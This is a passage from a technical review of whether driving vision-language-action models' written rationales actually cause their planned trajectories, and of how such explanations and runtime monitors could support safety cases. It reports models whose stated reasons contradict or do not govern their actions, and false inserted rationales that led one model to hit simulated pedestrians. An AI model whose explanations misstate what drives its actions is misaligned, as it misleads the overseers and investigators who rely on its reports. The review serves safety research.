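| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
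| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern and responded to all three edits that changed the decision. Its largest effect was 0.639 metres, against 3.28 metres for blank cameras:

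0.639 / 3.28 = 0.19, or 19%.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that rationales are only weakly coupled to driving. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, at least as far as the meaning of the text is concerned. For Alpamayo 1.5, it depends on what the effect is compared with. Editing the rationale had one-fifth the effect of blanking every camera, but that is such a drastic change that one-fifth of its effect can still matter on the road. The same edit moved the end of the trajectory by 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

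It is also unclear how much editing a rationale should change the trajectory. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and someone changes the rationale to "the path is clear", a good planner should keep braking. A small effect may therefore mean either that the planner ignores its text or that it checks the text against the cameras. ADE measures how far the trajectory moves but not in which direction, so a large effect doesn't show that the car did what the new text described.

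Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's rationale moved the planned trajectory no further than rewording the rationale did. A false rationale can push the model off course, but the rationale it generates usually seems to add little that the planner couldn't get from the images.

### Meaning or just words

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests in the CARLA simulator, partly in closed loop. To check their method, they took each model's own rationale out and put it back in, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

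Their results for ORION explain why it reacts to text but not to its meaning. They wrote several rationales intended to make ORION brake and one intended to make it accelerate. Only the one for accelerating made it brake more than usual. They then took a rationale that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. When they shuffled its words into nonsense, the figures were 81.4% and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts", which occurs in all of ORION's rationales on that route, had the largest effect, at 90.4% and 0.85 metres.

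ORION's trajectory therefore depends on its text, but in a way that makes the text useless as an explanation. Testing only whether an edit changes the plan would have missed this. A shuffled copy of the text is an easy control to add, and it complements the paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its rationales. On an empty road, a rationale about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 metres. A rationale for accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes can add up in closed loop, where the model drives the car. With the false rationale about a car ahead at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The false rationale for accelerating had no clear effect in closed loop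 on that road.

The researchers then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false rationale, that the car should accelerate because the road was clear. With its own rationales, the car always stopped. With the false one, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the text can override the cameras only when the obstacle is hard to see. The results fit that explanation, but four trials per obstacle are too few to locate a visibility threshold.

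They also warn that Alpamayo 1.5 learned from real video, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar to it and probably weakened its cameras' influence. They treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings of the kind the model was built for, so their figures are a better guide to its normal sensitivity, though only in open loop.

A third test found no effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's rationale with others that prescribed incompatible manoeuvres. The trajectory stayed the same, whichever of the model's other inputs they masked. But they used a single scene, and they present the result only as proof that such cases exist. An average effect of 0.639 metres over hundreds of events could easily include scenes in which the text has no influence. It is more surprising that masking inputs made no difference,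 since the CARLA results suggest that the text should matter more when the images are less useful. Repeating the test on a few hundred scenes would show whether this one was unusual.

Manalu et al. and Nguyen et al. both found that Alpamayo 1.5 depends on the content of its text more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen et al. attribute this to reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo 1.5 received. This is plausible because NVIDIA's method rewards agreement between text and action. But Nguyen et al. also describe Alpamayo 1.5 as having a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

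### Training without rationales or images

Another approach is to train models with and without rationales and compare how they drive. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan recordings. GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales with access to the scene's true labels and the path the human driver then took. The models also received "priors", a text description of the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal.

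They fine-tuned the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on different parts of this data. The scores below are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving.

| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and rationales | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and rationales | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model with neither images nor rationales drove as well as the model with both. This is the same ego-status shortcut seen on nuScenes, here in a model that also writes rationales. Song and colleagues therefore propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, that current training produces rationales as a by-product while the plan comes mainly from the priors.

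The table alone can't establish this because it compares different trained networks. A network that never learned to write rationales may have found another way to plan, and the network that did learn to write them might still use them. Manalu and colleagues make this objection and add that Song and colleagues didn't edit the rationales of a fixed model. But a version of the study does contain such a test. When the researchers replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. When they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, it fell to 92.27.

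The evidence is fairly strong that this model's plan barely used the rationale, but it barely used the images either. The test also favours the priors, because continuing the current motion is often good enough for three seconds.

In another test, they mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the rationale still justified the original direction, so a person reading it would have expected the car to go the opposite way from its plan.

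Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which didn't help, but their rewards covered only position, speed and output format, not whether the plan followed from the text. They also cite attention weights as evidence that the rationale and trajectory are disconnected. In the final layer, 27.0% of the trajectory tokens' attention went to the priors, 19.4% to the rationale and 1.8% to the images. A share of 19.4% is hardly a disconnection, and attention weights are a poor measure of influence, so the swapped decisions are much better evidence.

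The hypothesis describes the models that Song and colleagues trained and may describe many others. It does not hold for all driving VLAs, because editing Alpamayo 1.5's rationales changes what it plans.

### Left, right and stop

Researchers can check whether a rationale fits its trajectory without editing either. For every output whose rationale named a leftward or rightward manoeuvre, Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the trajectory ended on.

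| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On these figures, you could predict Alpamayo 1.5's direction as well by tossing a coin as by reading its rationale. But the curve of the road could account for some of this. Suppose the car nudges one metre to the left to pass a stopped truck on a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. Over 60 metres of driving, the bend alone carries the car about

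60² / (2 × 500) = 3.6 metres

to the right. The trajectory ends 2.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, and the test records a contradiction, although the car did exactly what the text described. A car that nudges left and then returns to its lane causes a similar problem, because its endpoint shows nothing about the nudge.

Both problems affect small nudges much more than turns at junctions. The 7-metre gap for AutoVLA suggests that many of its stated directions were real turns. AutoVLA also did well on PhysicalAI-AV, with 66 of 74, so the dataset alone can't explain the difference. But the models state directions in different scenes, and the Alpamayo rationales often concern nudges. Measuring the trajectory's largest sideways movement relative to the lane centre would settle whether Alpamayo's text and trajectory disagree. Until someone does that, the Alpamayo figures are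 weak evidence that they do.

A study of the same Alpamayo-R1 model reports the opposite. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran it three times on each of 100 PhysicalAI-AV clips. Every rationale for nudging or keeping to the lane matched the trajectory. They define action fidelity as 1 if the trajectory meets a rule for the stated action and 0 if it doesn't:

- A stop must end with a speed below 0.5 m/s.
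- A deceleration must pass a threshold of 1 m/s².
- A turn must move the car more than one metre sideways in the stated direction.

Without a stated rule for what counts as a nudge, the 100% figure is hard to interpret. The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things.

Mayumu and colleagues found the mismatches in speed instead. When the rationale was to stop, the trajectory met the rule in 62.1% of cases, and when it was to slow down, in 69.0%. They suggest that the trajectory decoder has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed, which is an odd explanation because the decoder outputs accelerations. The rule may account for some of the mismatches. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds to stop. Alpamayo-R1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so its plan would end with the car still moving at 2.2 m/s and would count as a failure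 to stop.

How well a model's text matches its planned trajectory doesn't establish whether the plan depends on the text. Nguyen and colleagues compared the stated change of speed with the planned one as the car approached various hazards. ORION's text and plan agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, although the meaning of the text had no effect on the plan. Alpamayo 1.5's text clearly influenced its plan, yet agreement fell as low as 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. The model had already slowed its own car to a crawl and planned to hold that speed, while the stated action was still to slow down.

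### Naming the right objects

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models know which things in a scene matter. It divides visible objects into three kinds:

- An object is *active* if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- It is *dormant* if it isn't active but could become so through one physically possible move within half a second.
- It is a *distractor* if it is neither.

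When a car drives through a green light, the light is labeled active, a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing is labeled dormant, and a car parked on the hard shoulder is labeled a distractor. The researchers used such labels for 850 nuScenes scenes to derive 7,285 yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, and human reviewers made corrections in 46% of the scenes. A later audit of 365 questions found three errors.

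Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best of the 13 models tested, with 70.6% of answers correct. Random guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9% and was one of four models below chance. Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so formatting may explain part of these low scores. ORION got 57.3% of the answers right but explained them poorly. The two language models that graded its explanations gave them an average of 0.19 out of 2.

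Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and trajectory error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error, 0.68 metres, but answered only 54.9% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it can't show whether any single model plans from its answers.

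Mayumu and colleagues scored the rationales themselves against the objects in the scene. Let E be the set of objects named in the text, S the objects actually present, and S_rel those close enough to count as relevant. Entity fidelity is

F = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S_rel|

If the relevant objects are the car ahead, a pedestrian and a car in the next lane, and the text names only the car ahead, then F = 1/3. Alpamayo-R1 averaged 35.3%.

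This score penalises the model for naming the cause of a decision in one short sentence, as NVIDIA trained it to do. In the example, the rationale gets 1/3 even if the car ahead was the only reason to slow down. The paper's most alarming result, 94 missed pedestrians, has the same weakness, because it counts outputs that didn't mention a pedestrian within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. Many of these pedestrians would be on the pavement, where a driver wouldn't mention them either.

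The overall fidelity of 42.5% is the average of entity fidelity and action fidelity (49.6%), not the share of rationales that were faithful. Neither component measures whether the trajectory depended on the text.

### Changing the scene instead of the text

A rationale that doesn't influence the trajectory could still accurately report its cause. For example, the same internal features might make the car brake and make the model write "red light". Researchers can detect this by editing the scene but not by editing the text.

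Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited as the reason in each rationale, along with its shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's rationales, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's, and discarded edits that left visible traces. The models then generated new rationales and trajectories. None of the new rationales treated the erased object as still present.

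This is encouraging, but it shows only that the rationale changes with the image. The trajectory didn't always change too. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's rationale changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened, or how much the trajectories changed on average. Those figures would show whether the named objects had affected the driving, especially if compared with a control in which the same tool erased an irrelevant object.

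Mayumu and colleagues instead blurred the front-camera images and covered a tenth of each. They sorted 265 outputs by what changed.

| What changed | Share of outputs | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory | 83.4% | Faithful |
| Trajectory only | 14.3% | Silent failure |
| Text only | 1.9% | Reason-only shift |
| Neither | 0.4% | Robust |

The names are too strong. Text and trajectory can both change for unrelated reasons, as they do in Car D. When blur shifts a path by only a few centimetres, "keep lane" is still a good description. Changing only the random seed also changed the rationale in 88 of the 100 clips. Without a comparison against repeated runs on clean images, it is hard to tell how many of the changes seen under blur were caused by it.

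The paper also gives a mathematical condition for faithfulness, I(R; T | X) ≈ 0. I(R; T | X) is the mutual information between the rationale R and the trajectory T for a given scene X, or how much knowing one reveals about the other once the scene is known. The condition wrongly counts a model that ignores its rationale as faithful and one that follows its rationale as unfaithful. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and a model writes "pass left" or "pass right" with equal probability and always does what it wrote. The text fully determines the direction, so the mutual information is one bit. If the model instead writes those words at random and ignores them when planning, the mutual information is zero.

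*CausalDriveBench* describes a change to the scene in words, such as a light that has turned red, and compares the model's new plan with a reference trajectory that passed checks for collisions and for staying on the road. ORION's plan was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. But the cameras still showed the original scene, so a planner that relies on them over the text isn't necessarily wrong.

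### Rewarding consistent rationales

If training created the gap between text and driving, a different reward might close it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a planner whose rationale has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right". A critic called Pinocchio checks five links:

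- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

For each link, the critic estimates the probability c that the two items are consistent. The reward is

r = −ADE + Σ ln c + a reward for using the right format

where ADE is the distance from the human driver's path. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum of logarithms is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, it drops to −2.72, so a single bad link costs a lot.

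Pinocchio is a small vision-language model trained on judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human annotators in roughly 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on drives in the United States.

| Training | ADE | Description fits images | Justification fits trajectory | All five links consistent |
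|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for ADE | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert rationales | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs overall, but its ADE was about 4% higher than with the reward for ADE alone. Its lead over the reward for matching expert rationales was modest, and it did worse at grounding descriptions in the images. Gemini both supplied the labels for the critic and graded the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

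To test whether consistency helps in rare situations, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and trajectory in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five scenes versus three and could easily be chance.

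Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A planner can write a perfectly consistent rationale and still compute its trajectory without using the text. Pinocchio's agreement reward, like NVIDIA's, doesn't distinguish such a planner from one that follows its text.

Whether faithfulness requires consistency depends on how faithfulness is defined. The paper defines it as the action being computed only through the text, and argues that the text and action must then make sense together. This assumes that the planner interprets the words in their ordinary sense. A planner that braked whenever it wrote "accelerate" would compute its action entirely through the text and still fail the consistency check. ORION's response to the rationale for accelerating suggests that such a mismatch can occur in practice.

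The missing experiment is to apply the five text edits, with paraphrased and shuffled controls, to the planner before and after training with Pinocchio. If rewriting the decision moved the trajectory further after training, and in the direction of the new text, the reward would have strengthened the causal link between rationale and trajectory. If only the consistency scores rose, the model would just have become better at describing its plans.

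## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case has to cover all the roads the car will use, but a rationale describes only one plan in one scene, even when it matches the trajectory and editing the rationale changes the trajectory.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the car, such as "the car yields to pedestrians at crossings in this city". The evidence is material that people can inspect, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that evidence is not enough without an argument. Records of successful test drives, for example, don't explain why the car should succeed on roads it hasn't driven.

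Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to identify defeaters, which are counterarguments they must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies this recent framework to driving.

### An argument about pedestrians

Suppose a developer wants to use explanations to support the claim about pedestrians. The argument could have four premises:

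1. The planner yields to pedestrians because it detects them.
2. The explanations show this, because they name the pedestrian whenever the car yields to one in testing.
3. The explanations are faithful.
4. The tested scenes represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

The developer concludes that the car will yield to pedestrians on the road.

Removing pedestrians from scenes and rerunning the planner would support the premise about detection. Even if that premise is true, the argument also needs a detection rate, because a planner could yield to every pedestrian it detects and still miss one in 50.

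AMLAS, a method for building safety cases around learned components, deals with this through measurable requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that, 50 metres from a crossing, must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. Engineers turn this into a requirement on the network's output, such as that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. They could test UniAD's tracker similarly, but DAVE-2 outputs only a steering value, so it has no boxes to measure.

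Reviewers can easily count the scenes in which the explanation names the pedestrian. They should also count those in which it names a pedestrian but the car doesn't yield.

Faithfulness is currently the weakest premise. Supporting it requires interventions with controls across many scenes, and in most driving VLAs tested so far, the meaning of the rationale had little or no effect on the trajectory. Another obvious defeater is that the car may have stopped for a red light rather than for the pedestrian. The developer could answer this with scenes in which a pedestrian is crossing and the light is green.

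Those scenes would support the premise about detection without any explanation. Explanations would add evidence if the developer measured how often they were faithful in a sample of edited scenes, then relied on them in similar scenes that were too numerous to edit. The argument would then depend on that measured rate and on whether the sample represents real driving.

### What 300 tests can establish

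Suppose engineers compare explanations with the results of removing objects in 300 independent scenes and find no contradictions. If the true rate of contradictions is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single contradiction among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

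One per cent is a very loose limit for driving. A planner that produces ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a 1% rate would allow 360 contradictions an hour. Most would be harmless, but if one in 10,000 led to a crash, the car would crash about once every 28 hours of driving.

For comparison, an illustrative target of one crash per 100,000 hours is one crash per 3.6 billion plans. Demonstrating a failure rate that low by testing individual plans would take about 10.8 billion independent tests without a failure.

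The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive plans cover only 30 seconds, and if the same pedestrian is in view throughout, they are closer to one test than to 300. Testing 300 scenes from sunny afternoons also doesn't establish an upper bound on the failure rate on wet nights.

The same calculation applies to test drives, which is one of the best reasons to want explanations. If engineers understood how a planner makes decisions, they could reason about situations they hadn't tested, as they do with a mechanical brake. But a network may detect pedestrians by their legs in daylight and by reflective clothing at night, so an explanation that is faithful in the tested scenes may not apply elsewhere.

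### Finding faults in development

In development, engineers can treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss an experiment in which McAfee researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Most people would struggle to work out why the car accelerated, but a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would point to the sign. Engineers could then remove the sticker and repeat the drive.

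In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how often SHAP gives a useful lead on the cause of a silent failure. A failure was silent if the end of the planned trajectory moved by more than a metre but the rationale stayed the same. They studied a driving VLA on 1,996 recorded clips, which they altered with seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, darkness and motion blur. SHAP divides a prediction among its input features by their Shapley values.

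The actual disturbance was among SHAP's five highest-ranked features in 52.9% of the silent failures examined. This can help an engineer decide what to investigate, but it is far too unreliable to serve as proof. Moreover, SHAP was explaining a separate statistical model that predicted how far the trajectory would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

Engineers can also overgeneralize from a correct explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study in which a SHAP analysis showed that sideways speed hardly affected a policy trained to follow another vehicle, and they suggest removing it from the inputs. Removing it makes sense for following a car in a straight line, but could be dangerous if the same policy later had to respond to a car cutting in.

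### Monitoring at runtime

A runtime monitor checks the system while it drives and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built one that uses saliency maps. They trained a steering network with PilotNet's design and computed a VisualBackProp map for each camera image. They then trained a second network to predict the steering error from the map. They counted errors of more than five degrees at the steering wheel as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe errors this monitor detected, and the share detected by a similar monitor that received the camera images instead of the maps.

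| Steering-wheel angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most in gentle bends and made no difference in the sharpest ones. But Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and detection rates mean little without one, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would detect every error. The steering network was also less accurate in sharp turns, so a monitor could score well there just by recognising a sharp turn.

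Later monitors include ThirdEye, which converts attention maps into a score for how suspicious an input looks. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses ThirdEye and SelfOracle as baselines. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct ordinary driving images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs an image poorly.

Driving VLAs allow a different kind of check, which compares each rationale with its trajectory. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built a monitor in which a judge, usually a language model, scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. This works even if the rationale is unfaithful. If the text describes keeping to the lane but the plan turns into the kerb, something has gone wrong, whether or not the text influenced the plan.

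The researchers collected 150 rationales with their trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim and labelled them by hand. They judged 50 of the rationales unreliable, mostly because the text cited something the camera images didn't support. They tested the monitor on the other 100, of which 26 didn't match their trajectories.

The judge performed much better when it was given the lane's position. In one scene, the rationale was to nudge left round a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the rationale described.

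When given lane information and using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor flagged 21 of the 26 disagreements and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 consistent pairs. Detecting unsafe plans was harder because many disagreements were harmless. The table compares two versions of the monitor with two simpler monitors that don't use the rationale.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe plans |
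|---|---|---|
| Rationale check, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |
| Rationale check, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 |
| Alarm for road users within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |

The best monitor detected 7 of 9 unsafe plans (78%) and raised an alarm on 20% of safe ones. With so few unsafe plans, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The two it missed matched their rationales, so even a perfect check for agreement between plan and rationale would have missed them. The monitor also flagged 7 of another 15 unsafe plans, which the researchers chose from hazardous scenes.

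The test was also easier than real driving because people had already removed the unreliable rationales, which came with another eight unsafe plans. A car would have to make that selection itself.

Judging plans quickly enough is also difficult, because Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new one every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan, and at 50 km/h a car covers 52 metres in that time. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took 0.10 seconds but raised more than twice as many false alarms as Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers did not time.

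Monitors that use a network's internal features may also give a warning too late. In Jeon and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policy, probes showed a clear sign of a collision only in the last second before it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Nine per cent of the plans in this test were unsafe, a far higher share than anyone would accept on the road. The next table varies that share and applies the best monitor's detection rate (7 of 9) and false-alarm rate (18 of 91) to a million plans.

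| Unsafe plans | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 100 | 70,000 | 180,000 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,778 | 195,824 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 197,782 | 0.04% |

If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 20%, only about one alarm in 2,500 is correct. At ten plans a second, the monitor would raise about two false alarms every second, and a safety driver would soon ignore them or switch the monitor off. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

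The monitor may do better on ordinary roads, because Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety and routine driving is probably easier to judge. They also tried waiting for two alarms in a row, using a smaller judge and the 92 pairs with enough history. Going by their figures, this cut false alarms from 16 to 2 among the 67 consistent pairs, which is still a 3% rate, but it also cut correct detections from 22 to 15 among the 25 inconsistent pairs.

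How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the alarm does. A monitor that only saves recordings for engineers to review can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, but a false alarm that makes the car brake hard on a motorway could cause a crash. Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded plans, so their results don't show whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer.

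### Investigating an incident

Atakishiyev and colleagues use the "Molly problem" to illustrate why explanations are needed after a crash. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop the car.

Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that cars keep a log of their actions and explanations. An investigator could use it to find out whether the car detected Molly and braked, registered the impact and stopped, and then called for help. Ordinary records of speed, braking and communications would answer several of these questions, so the explanations would mostly help the investigator work out why the car didn't brake in time.

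Such a log could mislead an investigator. In one of Atakishiyev and colleagues' tests, a car in a simulated scene drove through a red light. When they asked why the car had kept going, Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose model that interprets video, generated the explanation that the light was turning green. Video-LLaVA wasn't controlling the car, so even a correct explanation would have been a guess based on the video.

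Priyadershi and colleagues tried to identify the disturbance behind a changed trajectory from the signals it had affected. Their method was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than always naming the most common disturbance would have been (30.8%). In one case, a change in brightness moved the planned trajectory by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and a causal model pointed to a later symptom instead.

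Investigators have some advantages over a runtime monitor. They have weeks rather than milliseconds to work. They also know that something went wrong, so the rarity of failures no longer matters. And they can treat the car's rationale as a hypothesis and test it by replaying the crash with different objects removed, so they don't need to know how often rationales are faithful in general.

### Supporting a claim of safety before release

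Before release, explanations have to support a claim about future drives. Safety standards give developers considerable freedom in how to do this.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for autonomous products. Its publisher, UL, calls it technology-neutral and says it covers the validation of functions based on machine learning. The standard sets criteria for judging a safety case and, according to UL's description of the 2020 edition, doesn't require particular methods for most of the documents developers produce. The scope text ANSI publishes for the 2023 edition describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. A developer can therefore include saliency maps or rationales as evidence, but still has to argue that they are relevant and reliable.

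In AMLAS, engineers start from hazards, work out how the learned component could contribute to each one, set safety requirements for it, and collect evidence that it meets them. An explanation is useful in the argument only if it helps show that the component meets one of these requirements. Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to the learned component and focus mainly on supervised classification. This scope suits a pedestrian detector better than an end-to-end driving network, where the learned component does almost all the driving.

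ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, addresses explainability more directly. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, an annex treats it as a safety-related property. The specification describes how a triggering condition can activate a fault or weakness, causing an error that spreads through the system. Safety analysis has to identify these errors, faults and weaknesses, and the techniques listed in the specification include causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis.

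Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria for explanations from this specification, AMLAS and two ISO safety standards, and scored whether the output of six types of method could in principle meet each one. A heat map, for example, doesn't link causes to effects, so it can't meet a criterion that requires a causal chain.

| Type of method | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
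| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written rationale | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model, which represents causes and effects as a graph of arrows with equations attached, was clearly the best option for identifying hazards, investigating incidents and managing training data. At runtime, it tied with written rationales. SHAP and Grad-CAM were acceptable for verifying a trained model.

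Priyadershi and colleagues scored the methods themselves, and the ranking depends heavily on how they interpret the standards. They take the "causal" evidence the standards require to mean the effects of interventions, and they acknowledge that the methods would score more equally under other interpretations.

More importantly, a causal model can receive a full score even if its arrows are wrong. The fitted model contained a path to the trajectory from only three of the seven disturbances, or four with a looser statistical threshold. Simply comparing trajectories with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven. An assessor should give that comparison more weight than an incomplete graph, although the graph is closer to the form of evidence the standards seem to call for.

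Some recent work on safety cases for driving VLAs doesn't yet rely on explanations. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in CARLA and accepts spoken-style instructions. Their top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. They divide it into smaller claims, including that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, and then divide those by situation, such as overtaking or reversing. They list driving commentary as one of SimLingo's functions but leave arguments about explainability to future work.

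Explanations can already provide defeaters for a safety case. If an explanation suggests that a planner stops at crossings only when the car ahead stops, and a test on an edited scene confirms it, the developer has good reason to delay the release. A thousand explanations that correctly name pedestrians are weaker evidence for going ahead, because perhaps nobody has measured how often they are faithful, and the next pedestrian may appear in conditions the tests didn't cover.

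### The dispute over relying on explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can improve safety by helping people to take control in time, find faults, detect attacks, improve the system and check that it complies with regulations. Their case studies and small experiment show how explanations could help, but don't measure whether explanations reduce crashes.

Kuznietsov and colleagues are more cautious. They regard explainability as necessary for trustworthy AI, but not sufficient. Regulators need some insight into a system to audit it, and Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that black-box systems could not currently be certified as safe. An assessor can accept all of this and still test an explanation before relying on it.

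In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black-box model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended models that people can interpret from the start.

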